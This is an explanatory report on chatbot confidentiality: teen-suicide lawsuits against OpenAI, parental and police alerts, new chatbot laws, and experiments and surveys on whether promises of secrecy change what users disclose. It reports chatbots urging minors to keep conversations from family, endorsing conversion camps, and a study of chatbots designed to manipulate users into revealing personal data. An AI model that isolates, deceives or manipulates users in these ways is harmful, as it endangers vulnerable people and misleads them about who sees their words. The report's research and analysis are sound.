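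Both accounts of the chats could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still discourage a boy from letting his family find out on one important night. It is harder to say whether that reply contributed to his death, and no court has decided the question.

The case is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco. Lawyers asked in November 2025 for related suits to go to one judge, and a hearing followed on 30 January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that the judge, Ethan Schulman, was overseeing 33 suits by December 2026. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would free it from the stricter rules on defective products. The families say the company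 chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this is a design defect. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### Alerts to parents and the police

On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company was not referring self-harm conversations to the police, citing "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions", according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). Three weeks later, it announced a different policy for teenagers.

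In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) admitted that some of OpenAI's principles conflicted. He repeated his view that conversations with AI deserve the same level of protection as those with a doctor or lawyer, and said that OpenAI was developing security features to keep users' data private even from its own employees. Adults would have wide freedom in how they used ChatGPT, but automated systems would still look for major misuse, and people might review the most serious cases, such as a threat to someone's life.

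OpenAI would put safety before privacy and freedom for users under 18. Its *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day, described a system to estimate which users were minors. Altman wrote that if an under-18 user was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

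OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of that month. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI announces measures to protect teens using ChatGPT*, a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and OpenAI notifies the parent if its system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. Trained staff review the case before the alert goes out. The parent learns that something may be wrong but cannot read the conversation.

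Staff review and alerts to parents are difficult to combine with the strongest forms of confidentiality. Staff cannot review a chat that the operator cannot read. A model inside an enclave could still detect a crisis and show the user a helpline number, but a message to a parent would reveal something about a conversation that the service had described as sealed.

When Altman raised the idea of contacting authorities, OpenAI had not settled which ones it might call, what would trigger a call or how it would protect privacy, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. The company began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February, it also revised its criteria for telling the police about threats to others. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June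 2025 without alerting the police, and said it would have alerted them under the new criteria.

A later death raises doubts about how far the protection for teenagers reaches. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, seven months after Altman's statement. According to The San Francisco Focal, his family's lawsuit alleges that he had expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT since late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Parental alerts also work only if a parent has linked an account, and Habib's father said the family had never worried about the technology.

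OpenAI accepts that it may sometimes warn others, but it disputes that the law requires it to. In September 2026, it asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### What a therapist promises instead

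Therapists have had to reconcile confidentiality and safety for decades. They usually explain at the start that what a patient says is confidential except in cases of serious danger to the patient or someone else, suspected child abuse, and certain court orders. With a teenager, therapists often agree with the parents in advance on what will stay private. California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person.

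A therapist's patient knows the exceptions to confidentiality before saying anything that might fall under one. OpenAI explains ChatGPT's exceptions in policies and announcements that a distressed teenager is unlikely to have read. A therapist can also ask what a patient meant by an alarming remark, and can tell the patient before calling anyone. A reviewer at OpenAI sees text from a stranger and has to decide whether it describes a plan, fiction or a passing mood.

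ParentsTogether Action points out that teachers, social workers and health workers in the United States must report child abuse, and that therapists and school counsellors follow set procedures when a child talks about suicide. A child who tells a chatbot instead may never reach anyone with those duties. Some therapist characters on Character.AI listed the exceptions to confidentiality that a professional would give, but no professional was there to act on them.

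A therapist's duty of confidentiality restricts only the therapist. The patient can repeat the whole session to her sister, and a good therapist may encourage it. A chatbot that asks a user to keep their conversations secret is restricting the user instead. A chatbot could keep a user's chats strictly confidential and still ask, "Is there someone at home you could show this to?" An operator can train a model to do this without reading any user's chats.

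### When the parent is the danger

Critics of monitoring reply that people who expect an alert may keep quiet or take the conversation elsewhere. A teenager who knows ChatGPT might contact her mother can switch to a service that sends no alerts, perhaps one with fewer safeguards. Radesky herself says that young people go online with questions about their bodies, their mental health or stigmatised subjects because an adult might overreact or judge them.

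The best evidence for this concern comes from medicine. Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002), in *JAMA*, surveyed girls under 18 at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin. Fifty-nine per cent said that if the clinic had to tell their parents they were seeking prescribed contraceptives, they would stop using all its sexual health services, stop using particular services, or delay testing or treatment for infections. These were stated intentions about a different kind of secret, and an alert in a suicidal crisis is much rarer than a notice about contraception. Still, the survey suggests that the prospect of a call to parents can keep a large share of teenagers away from help.

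For some children an alert could be dangerous. In the Character.AI study, Emma tells a character described as a therapist for lesbians that she is attracted to girls and that her parents have suggested a gay conversion therapy camp. The character says there is nothing wrong with such camps. Emma needed an adult's help, but a message to her parents about that conversation could have led them to send her to the camp. ParentsTogether Action also recommends tools that let parents monitor interactions, which would expose a child in Emma's position. An alert could be even more dangerous for a child whose father hits her, if it reaches him first.

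Police involvement carries risks too. An officer sent to a house because of a chat log may frighten a family over a misread joke or mishandle a mental-health crisis. A higher threshold for alerts would reduce false alarms but miss more real emergencies. The scores in the Raine complaint show this difficulty, since the system gave 23 messages high-confidence scores but gave the last photograph a score of zero.

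Some of these problems have partial remedies. A teenager could choose a trusted adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school nurse, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that it planned to make it easier for users in distress to reach trusted contacts. Reviewers could look for signs of abuse at home before contacting a parent. ParentsTogether Action wants services to connect users in crisis to professional help immediately, and warns against removing them from the platform without support. An alert to a parent is still easier to defend when a life appears to be at risk than when a child is merely unhappy, because staying silent could do much more harm.

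### What the new laws say about secrecy

By the end of July 2026, 16 American states had passed laws on chatbots, ten of which had provisions for minors, according to JCOTS. Most aimed to reduce dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking. A White House order had discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, which led several states to concentrate on minors. Members of Congress had introduced bills to require warnings, breaks and age checks, and some would bar minors from AI companions, the Congressional Research Service reports.

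California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

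The referral that SB 243 requires goes to the user, not to a parent or the police, so a service could comply without breaking a confidence. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Some researchers think such reminders could backfire with isolated users. The law doesn't prohibit secrecy requests or exclusivity cues, so a chatbot could give a girl the required reminders and still ask her not to tell her mother about it.

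Washington's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, requires operators to take reasonable measures from 1 January 2027 to stop companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques on minors. These include encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults, trying to isolate them from family or friends, and trying to make them rely only on the chatbot for emotional support or feel guilty for leaving. Operators must also remind minors every hour, and adults every three hours, that the chatbot is not human.

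The Washington law would clearly apply to the art teacher's request to Olivia. Whether it covers the homework character's agreement to pose as Amir's school friend is less clear, because a company could argue that the character accepted his idea without encouraging it. The ban on manipulation protects only minors, so a lonely adult whose companion disparages all her friends would have to rely on more general consumer law.

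China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025, and final measures followed in 2026. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and told providers not to design services with the goal of replacing users' social lives. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. It also restricted providers from passing conversations to third parties or training on them without consent. However, if a user explicitly raised suicide, the draft required a staff member to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact, which is possible only if staff can read the chat.

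## Whether promises of secrecy change what people disclose

Some regulators call a promise of confidentiality material, some designers defend it as a comfort, and some child-safety groups fear it. All of them assume that it changes what people say. Robbins, who argues against a chatbot privilege, thinks people may talk anyway. The experiments so far suggest that cues like this can change how people feel about confiding. Researchers often haven't measured what people actually confide, and where they have, the effect looks small or inconsistent.

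"Disclosing more" can mean feeling more comfortable, writing more, or revealing more sensitive things. A person may feel more comfortable without saying anything new, and a long message about her favourite films would score higher on a word count than one short sentence about an abortion. Sensitivity matters most if somebody else reads the chat, but comfort and length are easier to measure.

### A stranger who forgets

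The experiment closest to this question is *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, by Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel of Aalborg University in Denmark. They recruited Americans online for two sessions, and 127 people completed both. For 63 of them, the chatbot introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" and said "I won't remember what you share", adding that this would help it avoid judging them. The other 64 met a "friendly companion" that said it would remember and get to know them better.

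Each participant had two conversations about a day apart, typically lasting about three minutes. The chatbot asked about loneliness, lost relationships and what held the person back from making friends in one conversation, and about books, sport, music and cooking in the other. Half the participants got the emotional questions first. Everyone got the same questions, and a language model wrote only the short acknowledgements between questions. Participants then rated the experience on seven-point scales, and the researchers counted their words.

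| Measure | Stranger | Companion | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in disclosing, both sessions | 5.93 | 5.65 | No |
| Comfort, emotional questions in the first session | about 5.9 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Comfort, emotional questions in the second session | 6.04 | 5.87 | No |
| Self-rated honesty, both sessions | 6.58 | 6.45 | No |
| Words written per session | 83.7 | 71.3 | No |
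| Wish to continue, after a first session on hobbies | 4.43 | 5.48 | Yes |

People were more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion when the conversation began with loneliness. If the introductions made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about 1.6 per cent of the time. That is reasonable evidence, but Cox and colleagues tested six outcomes with several comparisons each, so one or two chance findings would not be surprising. When the conversation began with an easy discussion of hobbies, the gap in comfort was no longer statistically significant, and people liked the companion better.

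On the emotional questions, people wrote an average of 86 words to the stranger and 73 to the companion. The margin of error runs from about 30 more words to the stranger to about 3 fewer, so the true difference could be zero or sizeable. Word count is also a poor measure of openness, since participants who thought chatbots were intelligent wrote less, even though they enjoyed the conversations more and felt closer to the chatbot.

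Nobody knows whether people told the stranger anything more sensitive, because the researchers chose not to read the chats. Some participants thought they had, including one who wrote, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info." But people's explanations of their own behavior are unreliable, and those who talked to the companion may have shared the same things without mentioning it.

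The design also doesn't isolate the effect of promising confidentiality. The two chatbots differed in the relationship they offered, in what they said about memory and in the benefit they claimed for it. In the second session, the companion's window also displayed the earlier conversation. People might relax with a stranger because strangers don't judge, regardless of what they remember. There was no third chatbot that said nothing about memory, so the gap may have arisen because the companion made people uneasy. Several participants found it intrusive, and one thought it was "just harvesting some info". If so, the experiment is better evidence that people hold back when a chatbot honestly says it will remember than that they disclose more when it says it won't.

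The researchers logged everything participants typed, including the words the stranger said it would not retain, and used the logs to fix technical faults and count words. Participants often said they opened up partly because they believed their data would not be retained. One felt able to be honest because "my thoughts were not collected and saved", although the log contained them. The stranger's greeting said only that it would not remember, but this participant took that to mean it would not store anything either. Temporary chats can lead users to make the same mistake.

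The promise to forget also led some people to expect intimate questions. One participant was puzzled when, after that introduction, the chatbot asked about "nothing that I would consider a secret".

### Promises in surveys, from 1978 to 1996

Survey researchers had seen this reaction decades earlier. In three experiments in 1992, Singer, Hippler and Schwarz gave people more or less elaborate assurances of confidentiality before a survey on harmless subjects. The more elaborate the assurance, the less willing people were to take part. They seemed to infer that anyone who promised so much secrecy must be about to ask something embarrassing.

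That finding comes from a large literature on questionnaires, telephone surveys and door-to-door interviews, which *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau* (Mayer, 2002) reviewed for the American census. Most of these studies measured whether people took part or skipped a question. The studies are old, and a census form is very different from a companion chatbot. But they varied the promise itself, which the chatbot experiments mostly have not done.

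Promises of confidentiality helped a little when the questions were sensitive. In a 1978 experiment on consent, Eleanor Singer found that few people refused to answer any question. On the questions that more than 3 per cent skipped, all of them about behaviour, an assurance of absolute confidentiality reduced refusals, in some cases significantly. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a 1995 analysis by Singer, Von Thurn and Miller that pooled the available experiments, found no general benefit from stronger assurances, but a small and fairly robust one where the data were sensitive.

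In other studies, promises of confidentiality had no effect or backfired. Dillman, Singer and Clark sent census questionnaires to 30,000 households to test two differently worded assurances, and the wording did not significantly change how many were returned. Telling households that the law required a reply did increase returns. Frey reminded people about confidentiality partway through a telephone survey in 1986, and more of them then refused to give their income. Reamer concluded in 1979 that spoken guarantees might have made participants more apprehensive without improving their answers.

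People expect promises of secrecy to increase disclosure more than they do. In a survey Singer reported in 1984, almost three-quarters of respondents thought a promise of confidentiality would make people more willing to give an interview. Among those who disagreed, 44 per cent said there was no guarantee that anyone would keep the promise. A chatbot user's claim that she confided because of a promise should therefore be checked against some evidence of what she would have said without it.

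These results suggest that, for chatbots, a short assurance might work better than a long one, and that timing matters. A chatbot that brings up confidentiality before a chat about cooking may put the user on guard. Character.AI's Therapist gave its assurance after the tester asked for one. Someone who asks is already worried, so a quick yes could reassure them without raising a new concern. This is a guess, because no survey experiment in Mayer's review tested that situation.

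A real change in who sees the answers can have a much larger effect. American soldiers returning from deployment fill in a health form that goes into their military records, where admitting trauma symptoms might affect later postings. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, describe a 2011 study in which soldiers who answered the same checklist anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms. A chatbot user who has never thought about who might read the chat has less reason than those soldiers to change what she says when promised secrecy.

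### Believing that nobody is listening

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people confide more easily when they think no human is listening. The researchers recruited 239 adults in Los Angeles for an interview with a "virtual human", an animated woman on a screen who asked about subjects such as sleep and mood, nodded, and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that". They told some participants that artificial intelligence ran her, and others that a colleague in another room controlled her and could see and hear them. They told both groups that the system kept them anonymous.

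Participants who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged than those who believed they were talking to a human, averaging 16.5 on the fear scale against 18.6. They also tried less hard to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Both differences are modest, and neither measures what people said. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had only people's own reports of how inclined they were to disclose.

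The researchers also separately varied whether a hidden operator or the software chose the questions, and this made no difference to participants' fear or impression management. Some people who thought they were alone with a machine had a human listening, and their false belief seems to have eased them as much as the true belief eased others. Of the older experiments, this one comes closest to comparing a true cue with a false one, although it dealt with who was listening at the time, not who might read or watch a recording later.

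The analysis covered at most 145 people. Much of the loss came from a final check that asked participants who had controlled the interviewer. The researchers dropped at least 64 people, more than a quarter of those recruited, for answering incorrectly. The results therefore show the effect only on people who believed what the researchers told them. People who believe a computer is in control may also differ from those who believe a person is, which weakens the comparison.

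The same group published a journal article that year on what people disclosed. According to USC Today, the university's news service, people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed that no human was in on the conversation. Lucas and colleagues likewise summarise it as showing that participants gave more personal details. By contrast, Ho, Hancock and Miner's participants, who were typing, disclosed just as much whether they believed they were confiding in a person or a chatbot. The belief may have mattered more to the Los Angeles participants because they were speaking and the second group knew that somebody was watching their faces.

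In 2013 the group had also tested its virtual interviewer on National Guard members back from a year in Afghanistan. Twenty-four of them answered three questions about post-traumatic stress on the official form, on an anonymised version and in conversation with the virtual interviewer. They reported the most symptoms to the virtual interviewer. Since the anonymised form was just as private, the researchers attributed the difference to rapport with the interviewer.

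That conclusion is uncertain because the soldiers always met the virtual human after completing the anonymised form, and the researchers reworded the questions slightly to fit the conversation. Practice or wording could have contributed to the difference. In a second, larger sample, the difference approached but did not reach statistical significance. The privacy assurance was also limited and specific. The researchers told the soldiers that nobody would observe the interview and that the research team would not share the recordings. The soldiers were a small group with much to lose, and they reported symptoms even though they had been told that recordings existed.

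### A casual setting without any promise

In *Strangers on a Plane*, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) got people to admit more without promising them anything. In one of their four experiments, 200 students at Carnegie Mellon University used a laptop to answer 15 intrusive questions about drugs, sex and spying on other people. One version of the survey carried the university's crest and the title "Executive Council Survey on Ethical Behaviors". Another had a cartoon devil and asked, in red letters, "How BAD Are U???" A third was plain.

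Students admitted to an average of 28 per cent of the behaviours on the devil's page, 21 per cent on the plain one and 17 per cent on the official one. On the devil's page, 45 per cent admitted to secretly reading someone else's email, compared with 29 per cent on the official one. Yet 30 other students who saw both of these designs rated the devil's page as much less secure. People can tell which page is riskier when they compare them, but apparently don't make that judgement while filling one in.

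The pattern held in a survey of 890 visitors to the *New York Times* website. They admitted to intrusive behaviours more often when they did so indirectly, while rating how unethical the behaviour was (24 per cent), than when the survey asked them outright (19 per cent). Admissions did not differ significantly for tame questions, such as one about littering. A further experiment with students ruled out the explanation that the devil image made bad behaviour seem cooler. The image did make the questions seem slightly less intrusive.

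In the last experiment, 769 people first did what looked like an unrelated task. Some identified endangered fish in photographs, and others identified phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. In the fish group, the devil's page again drew more admissions than the official one (33 per cent against 29). A few minutes of thinking about fraud eliminated this difference in the phishing group.

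John and colleagues could not check whether the admissions were true, and ticking "yes" on a survey differs from telling a chatbot about your marriage. But if the results carry over, a casual companion that never mentions privacy might draw out as much as one that promises secrecy, and a formal assurance could even reduce disclosure by reminding users that they have something to protect. Banning false assurances would then end the deception, but people would still disclose much of what they do now. The researchers also avoid claiming that privacy reminders lead to better decisions. Reminders make people warier, which helps only those who were disclosing too much.

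### Warmth, memory and second thoughts

Conversation itself draws people out. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020) had about 600 gamers answer mostly open-ended questions about game trailers, half on an ordinary online form and half in a chat. The chat produced more informative and specific answers. Game trailers are hardly an intimate subject, though, and a human-like manner doesn't always help. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment by Sannon and others in which people were less willing to share sensitive information, such as financial or health worries, with a chatbot that had a personality. They also mention a customer service chatbot that users trusted more when it told them where their information was stored, so operators may have less to lose than they fear from being open about storage.

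The largest recent experiment tested an assurance of confidentiality only in combination with other tactics. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with different instructions. One kind only chatted. A second openly asked for personal details at every turn, and a third did something useful for the user before asking. The fourth, which the researchers call reciprocal, also offered empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, avoided judgement and assured the user of confidentiality. A program then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories.

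The reciprocal chatbots obtained significantly more personal details than the ordinary ones, which simply chatted, but significantly fewer than the two blunter kinds. Users saw less privacy risk in the reciprocal chatbots than in the blunter ones, and trusted them about as much as the ordinary ones. They also lied less to the reciprocal chatbots: of the 40 participants who the researchers confirmed had given false details, 33 had talked to a blunter chatbot and four to a reciprocal one. The program counted whatever people typed, so invented answers may account for part of the blunter chatbots' lead.

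Zhan and colleagues did not test the assurance on its own, so the warmth or the stories could account for the whole effect. One participant credited "the way they were making conversation". A separate comparison also suggests that people may disclose without the assurance. When the researchers offered a form that asked for personal details in return for a more personalised chat, 24 per cent of people filled in at least part of it, while more than 90 per cent of those who talked to one of the data-seeking chatbots disclosed something. Most of those chatbots had no instruction to promise confidentiality.

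A chatbot's memory seems to encourage people to confide in it while also making them worry about privacy. Cox and colleagues describe earlier work in which a chatbot that brought up a user's previous remarks was more engaging but raised privacy concerns. Jo and others found that long-term memory made a chatbot feel familiar and encouraged people to share, but raised similar concerns. Two three-minute sessions are weak evidence about a companion app that someone uses for a year. By then the user may value being remembered far more than being forgotten, and a claim of special closeness such as "nobody knows you like I do" may matter more than any claim that the chatbot won't remember.

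People also sometimes type things in the moment that they would not choose to leave on record. *Disclose with Care* (2026) reports an experiment in which 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with an interviewing chatbot. Afterwards, some could not change their transcript, some could edit it freely, and some could edit it with help from an AI tool. Oversharing was common, and AI-aided editing reduced the identifying details but kept the answers useful for research. The tool may have nudged people towards cutting, so the edited transcripts aren't a pure record of their preferences. But letting users remove statements at the end of a chat would help them whether or not a promise of secrecy had prompted the disclosure, and few operators could object that it ruins the conversation.

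### The missing experiment

None of these chatbot experiments compared people who were promised confidentiality with people who used the same chatbot without that promise. Such an experiment would not be technically hard. Participants would be randomly split into three equal groups, and all would talk to one model with the same name, manner and questions. The first group would read "Nobody else will see this conversation", and the researchers would keep that promise. The second would read the same sentence, but the researchers would store and read the chats. The third would read nothing about privacy.

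The first two groups would have the same experience until the end, so they should disclose equally. Comparing both of them with the third would show how the promise affects disclosure. If the effect is as small as the survey research suggests, say a fifth of a standard deviation, the experiment would need nearly 300 people in each group (1.5 × (2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 294) for a good chance of detecting it. The total would be about 880 people, seven times as many as Cox and colleagues had.

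Researchers can't read chats that they have truthfully promised nobody will see, but a program like the one Zhan and colleagues used could score each conversation for length and sensitive subjects, then delete the text. The researchers could check the program's accuracy on the other two groups. They would want separate figures for comfort, word count and how sensitive the subjects were, and a way to catch invented answers. Another version of the study could give the assurance only to people who asked for it, since the survey results suggest that an unprompted assurance may work differently.

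An ethics committee would have good reason to hesitate over a study that lied to lonely people about who reads their confessions. Researchers already use milder forms of concealment. Zhan and colleagues withheld their full purpose at first, then explained it and let participants withdraw their data. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) did not tell its student participants that it was studying privacy, and gave them realistic tasks containing data they were encouraged to treat as their own. Having participants confide someone else's secrets would lower the risk, but it would probably give them little relief.

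The researchers would start comparing the true promise with the false one once they had told all the participants what had happened to their words. They could ask straight away about anger, regret and trust, and count how many people wanted their data deleted. A few weeks later they could ask whether the relief had lasted, and whether the people who had heard the false promise had confided in anyone since.

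## Whether people who confide in chatbots know their words are kept

An operator accused of deception could reply that its users already know the company stores their chats and confide in the chatbot anyway. On that view, "this stays between us" misleads nobody, because users read it as a polite convention, like "your obedient servant" at the end of a letter.

People say in surveys that they worry about privacy, yet they share personal details freely. Researchers call this the privacy paradox. It could mean that people know the risk and accept it, but people who did not know what happened to their words would behave the same way.

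### Teenagers, students and chatbot users

Susan Barnes, a communication scholar, helped establish the idea of a privacy paradox with a 2006 article in the journal *First Monday* about American teenagers on social networks. The teenagers posted personal information freely and were then surprised when their parents read their online journals. Barnes thought they often did not understand how public the internet was, so the paradox began partly as an observation about people who misjudged who could read their posts.

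In a 2007 paper, Norberg, Horne and Horne tested whether people disclose more than they say they will. They asked about two dozen graduate students which personal information they would be willing to give a company. About three months later, a person posing as a market researcher asked the same students for that information, and they gave significantly more than they had said they would. A second, larger study found a similar gap. These experiments compared people's intentions with their behavior, which is narrower than measuring how much they cared about privacy. It is also harder to refuse someone in person than to predict that you will refuse.

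Some people also use chatbots despite expecting AI to make their data less secure. In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults for *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026), and 71 per cent expected wider use of AI to reduce the security of their data. About half of adults now use chatbots (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). If exactly half do, at least 21 per cent of adults both use chatbots and expect this harm (71 + 50 − 100), though many of them may use chatbots only for impersonal tasks such as finding recipes.

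In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 per cent of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, and they ranked it as more sensitive than the contents of their email.

### Why people worry and confide anyway

One explanation is that people weigh the benefits of confiding against the possible harm and decide that the benefits are greater. Their decision depends heavily on how likely they think exposure is. Suppose a woman wants to tell a chatbot about a debt she has hidden from her family. Telling it would benefit her by 10 units, and exposure would harm her by 500. She should confide if she thinks the risk of exposure is below 2 per cent (10 ÷ 500).

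Suppose confiding in a chatbot is worth 10 to a user, and she would lose 500 if her words were exposed. She believes the risk of exposure is 0.5 per cent, which makes her expected loss 2.5, so she confides because she expects to come out 7.5 ahead. If the true risk is 5 per cent, her expected loss is 25 and she is 15 worse off. An observer sees the same confession in both cases, so it is evidence of what she prefers only if she is right about the risk, and otherwise shows only what she believed.

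Other people might confide even if they knew about the 5 per cent risk. Somebody with less to lose might put the harm from exposure at 50, which would make confiding a sensible choice. Somebody else might have present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the present. The economist Alessandro Acquisti argued in 2004 that this could lead even people who value privacy to give it up, because the reward is immediate and any harm comes later. If the woman with the debt counts later harm at only a third of its size, the expected loss of 25 feels like 8.3 and she confides, though she may regret it afterwards.

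Draper and Turow (2019) use the term "digital resignation" for what people feel when they want to control what companies know about them but believe they can't. They argue that companies encourage this feeling, for instance with policies too opaque to be useful. A resigned user may think the company already has enough information to expose her, so keeping quiet about a debt would protect nothing.

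| The user's view of the risk | Cost she sets against the 10 | What she expects from confiding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 2.5 | A gain of 7.5 |
| 5 per cent | 25 | A loss of 15, so she says nothing |
| 5 per cent, but exposure would cost her only 50 | 2.5 | A gain of 7.5 |
| 5 per cent, with later costs counted at a third | 8.3 | A gain of 1.7 |
| The same whether she confides or not | 0 | A gain of 10 |

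A false promise of secrecy makes confiding seem less risky. If it lowers a woman's estimate of the risk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it leads her to confide when she would otherwise have said nothing, and she is worse off as a result. It makes little difference to the resigned user, who would have confided anyway.

In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), the law professor Daniel Solove argues that the paradox does not exist. Surveys measure how much people value privacy in general, whereas experiments record one decision to give one piece of information to one recipient, so the results can differ without contradiction. Solove adds that nobody could manage their privacy separately with every company that holds their data, so people's individual choices reveal little about which rules they would want.

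By Solove's argument, a user's confession to a chatbot does not prove that she was happy for the company to keep it, nor does her general worry about AI prove that the chatbot fooled her. To find out, researchers have to ask her what she thought would happen to her words.

### What users say they know

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults in mid-2024 who used a chatbot at least weekly, drawn from a broadly representative sample of 3,270. Of these users, 53.8 per cent did not know that companies could use their data to improve a model, another 10.5 per cent believed that companies did not, and only 35.8 per cent knew. Asked about opting out, 76.5 per cent were not sure whether they could.

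The American figures are more recent and come from *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a report on a survey that the search company DuckDuckGo ran itself. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* reports that 1,944 adults from an online panel answered between 17 and 27 June 2026. DuckDuckGo set quotas to match the census on age, gender and region, and did not weight the results. It states a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, but that kind of figure assumes a random sample, and people who sign up to a survey panel are not a random sample. DuckDuckGo also benefits commercially if readers worry about ordinary chatbots, because it runs Duck.ai, which passes users' questions to other companies' models without the users' IP addresses. The report ends by promoting that service.

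In this survey, 53 per cent did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25 per cent knew that courts or law enforcement could subpoena a chat. DuckDuckGo also tested six facts:

- courts and law enforcement can subpoena chats
- a lawsuit can make chats public
- employers can see into work accounts
- settings for storage and deletion differ between providers
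- free accounts often have weaker protection than paid ones
- the company's employees can review conversations

Forty-three per cent of respondents knew none of them, and neither did about a third of those who called themselves active AI users.

The British survey wasn't connected to a product and found a similar lack of knowledge about training, so DuckDuckGo's commercial interest probably didn't create the result. But neither survey included the most basic question, whether the company still has a copy after the user closes the chat. Someone could assume it does without ever having thought about training or subpoenas. The figures show widespread ignorance of what companies may do with stored chats, but they are weaker evidence about whether people know the chats are stored.

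DuckDuckGo found that 32 per cent of AI users had confided something to a chatbot that they had kept from people they might normally tell, such as a friend, a colleague or a doctor. Among chatbot users who described themselves as enthusiasts, the figure was 56 per cent. This gives the operators some support, because enthusiasts probably know more than most people about how chatbots work, and they confide the most. But 58 per cent of respondents said they were uncomfortable with companies training on their conversations, and half hadn't known about the practice, so it is hard to say that people have accepted it.

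Users also make nearly opposite mistakes about where their disclosures go. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) cites earlier research in which most users wrongly assumed that a sensitive disclosure stayed inside one chat session. Some participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) instead thought that a chatbot's memory of them became part of the model's general training, where it might reach other users. People who believe this overestimate what the memory feature does and may keep quiet for no good reason.

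### What they say when someone asks them to explain

Interviews are better than surveys at showing how people hold several beliefs at once. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans in August and September 2024 for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025). All used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for their mental health at least once a month. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it.

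Seventeen of the 21 people had only a vague idea of how the company stored or used what they typed. Seven believed that health-privacy law such as HIPAA protected their chats, though it generally doesn't. Thirteen said they never read privacy policies. Still, 13 worried that their chats might reach employers, insurers or other outsiders.

Ten of the 21 people took precautions, such as leaving out names or asking the chatbot to treat the story as fiction. The other 11 took none, and some of them gave more than one reason. Seven said that relief now mattered more than some distant harm, five thought that protecting themselves was pointless, and five hoped their data would help other people.

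Nearly every explanation applies to one woman in the study, a college student with a part-time job who wanted a counsellor but could not afford one. The chatbot therefore offered her something of real value. She put aside thoughts of future harm and asked herself, "What can I do right now?" She also assumed she had the same written assurance of confidentiality that a therapist would give her, saying "I assume that's on what I click to agree and submit." An economist could describe her as weighing risks against benefits or as giving in to present bias, but she was mistaken about part of the risk. A chatbot that told her their talks were confidential would have reinforced that mistake.

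Kwesi and colleagues also noticed that people tended to treat emotional disclosures as less risky than financial ones. One man, who had told a chatbot about his weight because he did not want to burden his wife with it, was mainly afraid of hackers getting his credit card. He said anyone who broke into his data would be "disappointed". He may have had little to lose, and may also have underestimated what it would be like if his wife or an insurer read what he had written.

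Companion users seem to know more about the company, and to trust the chatbot despite what they know. In February and March 2025, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 adults who used apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and distinguished privacy towards the companion, as if it were another person, from privacy towards the company behind it. People felt very safe with the companion. One said of her Replika that "there's no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". But another, asked about deleting chats, was sure the company would "keep a copy on their side of things".

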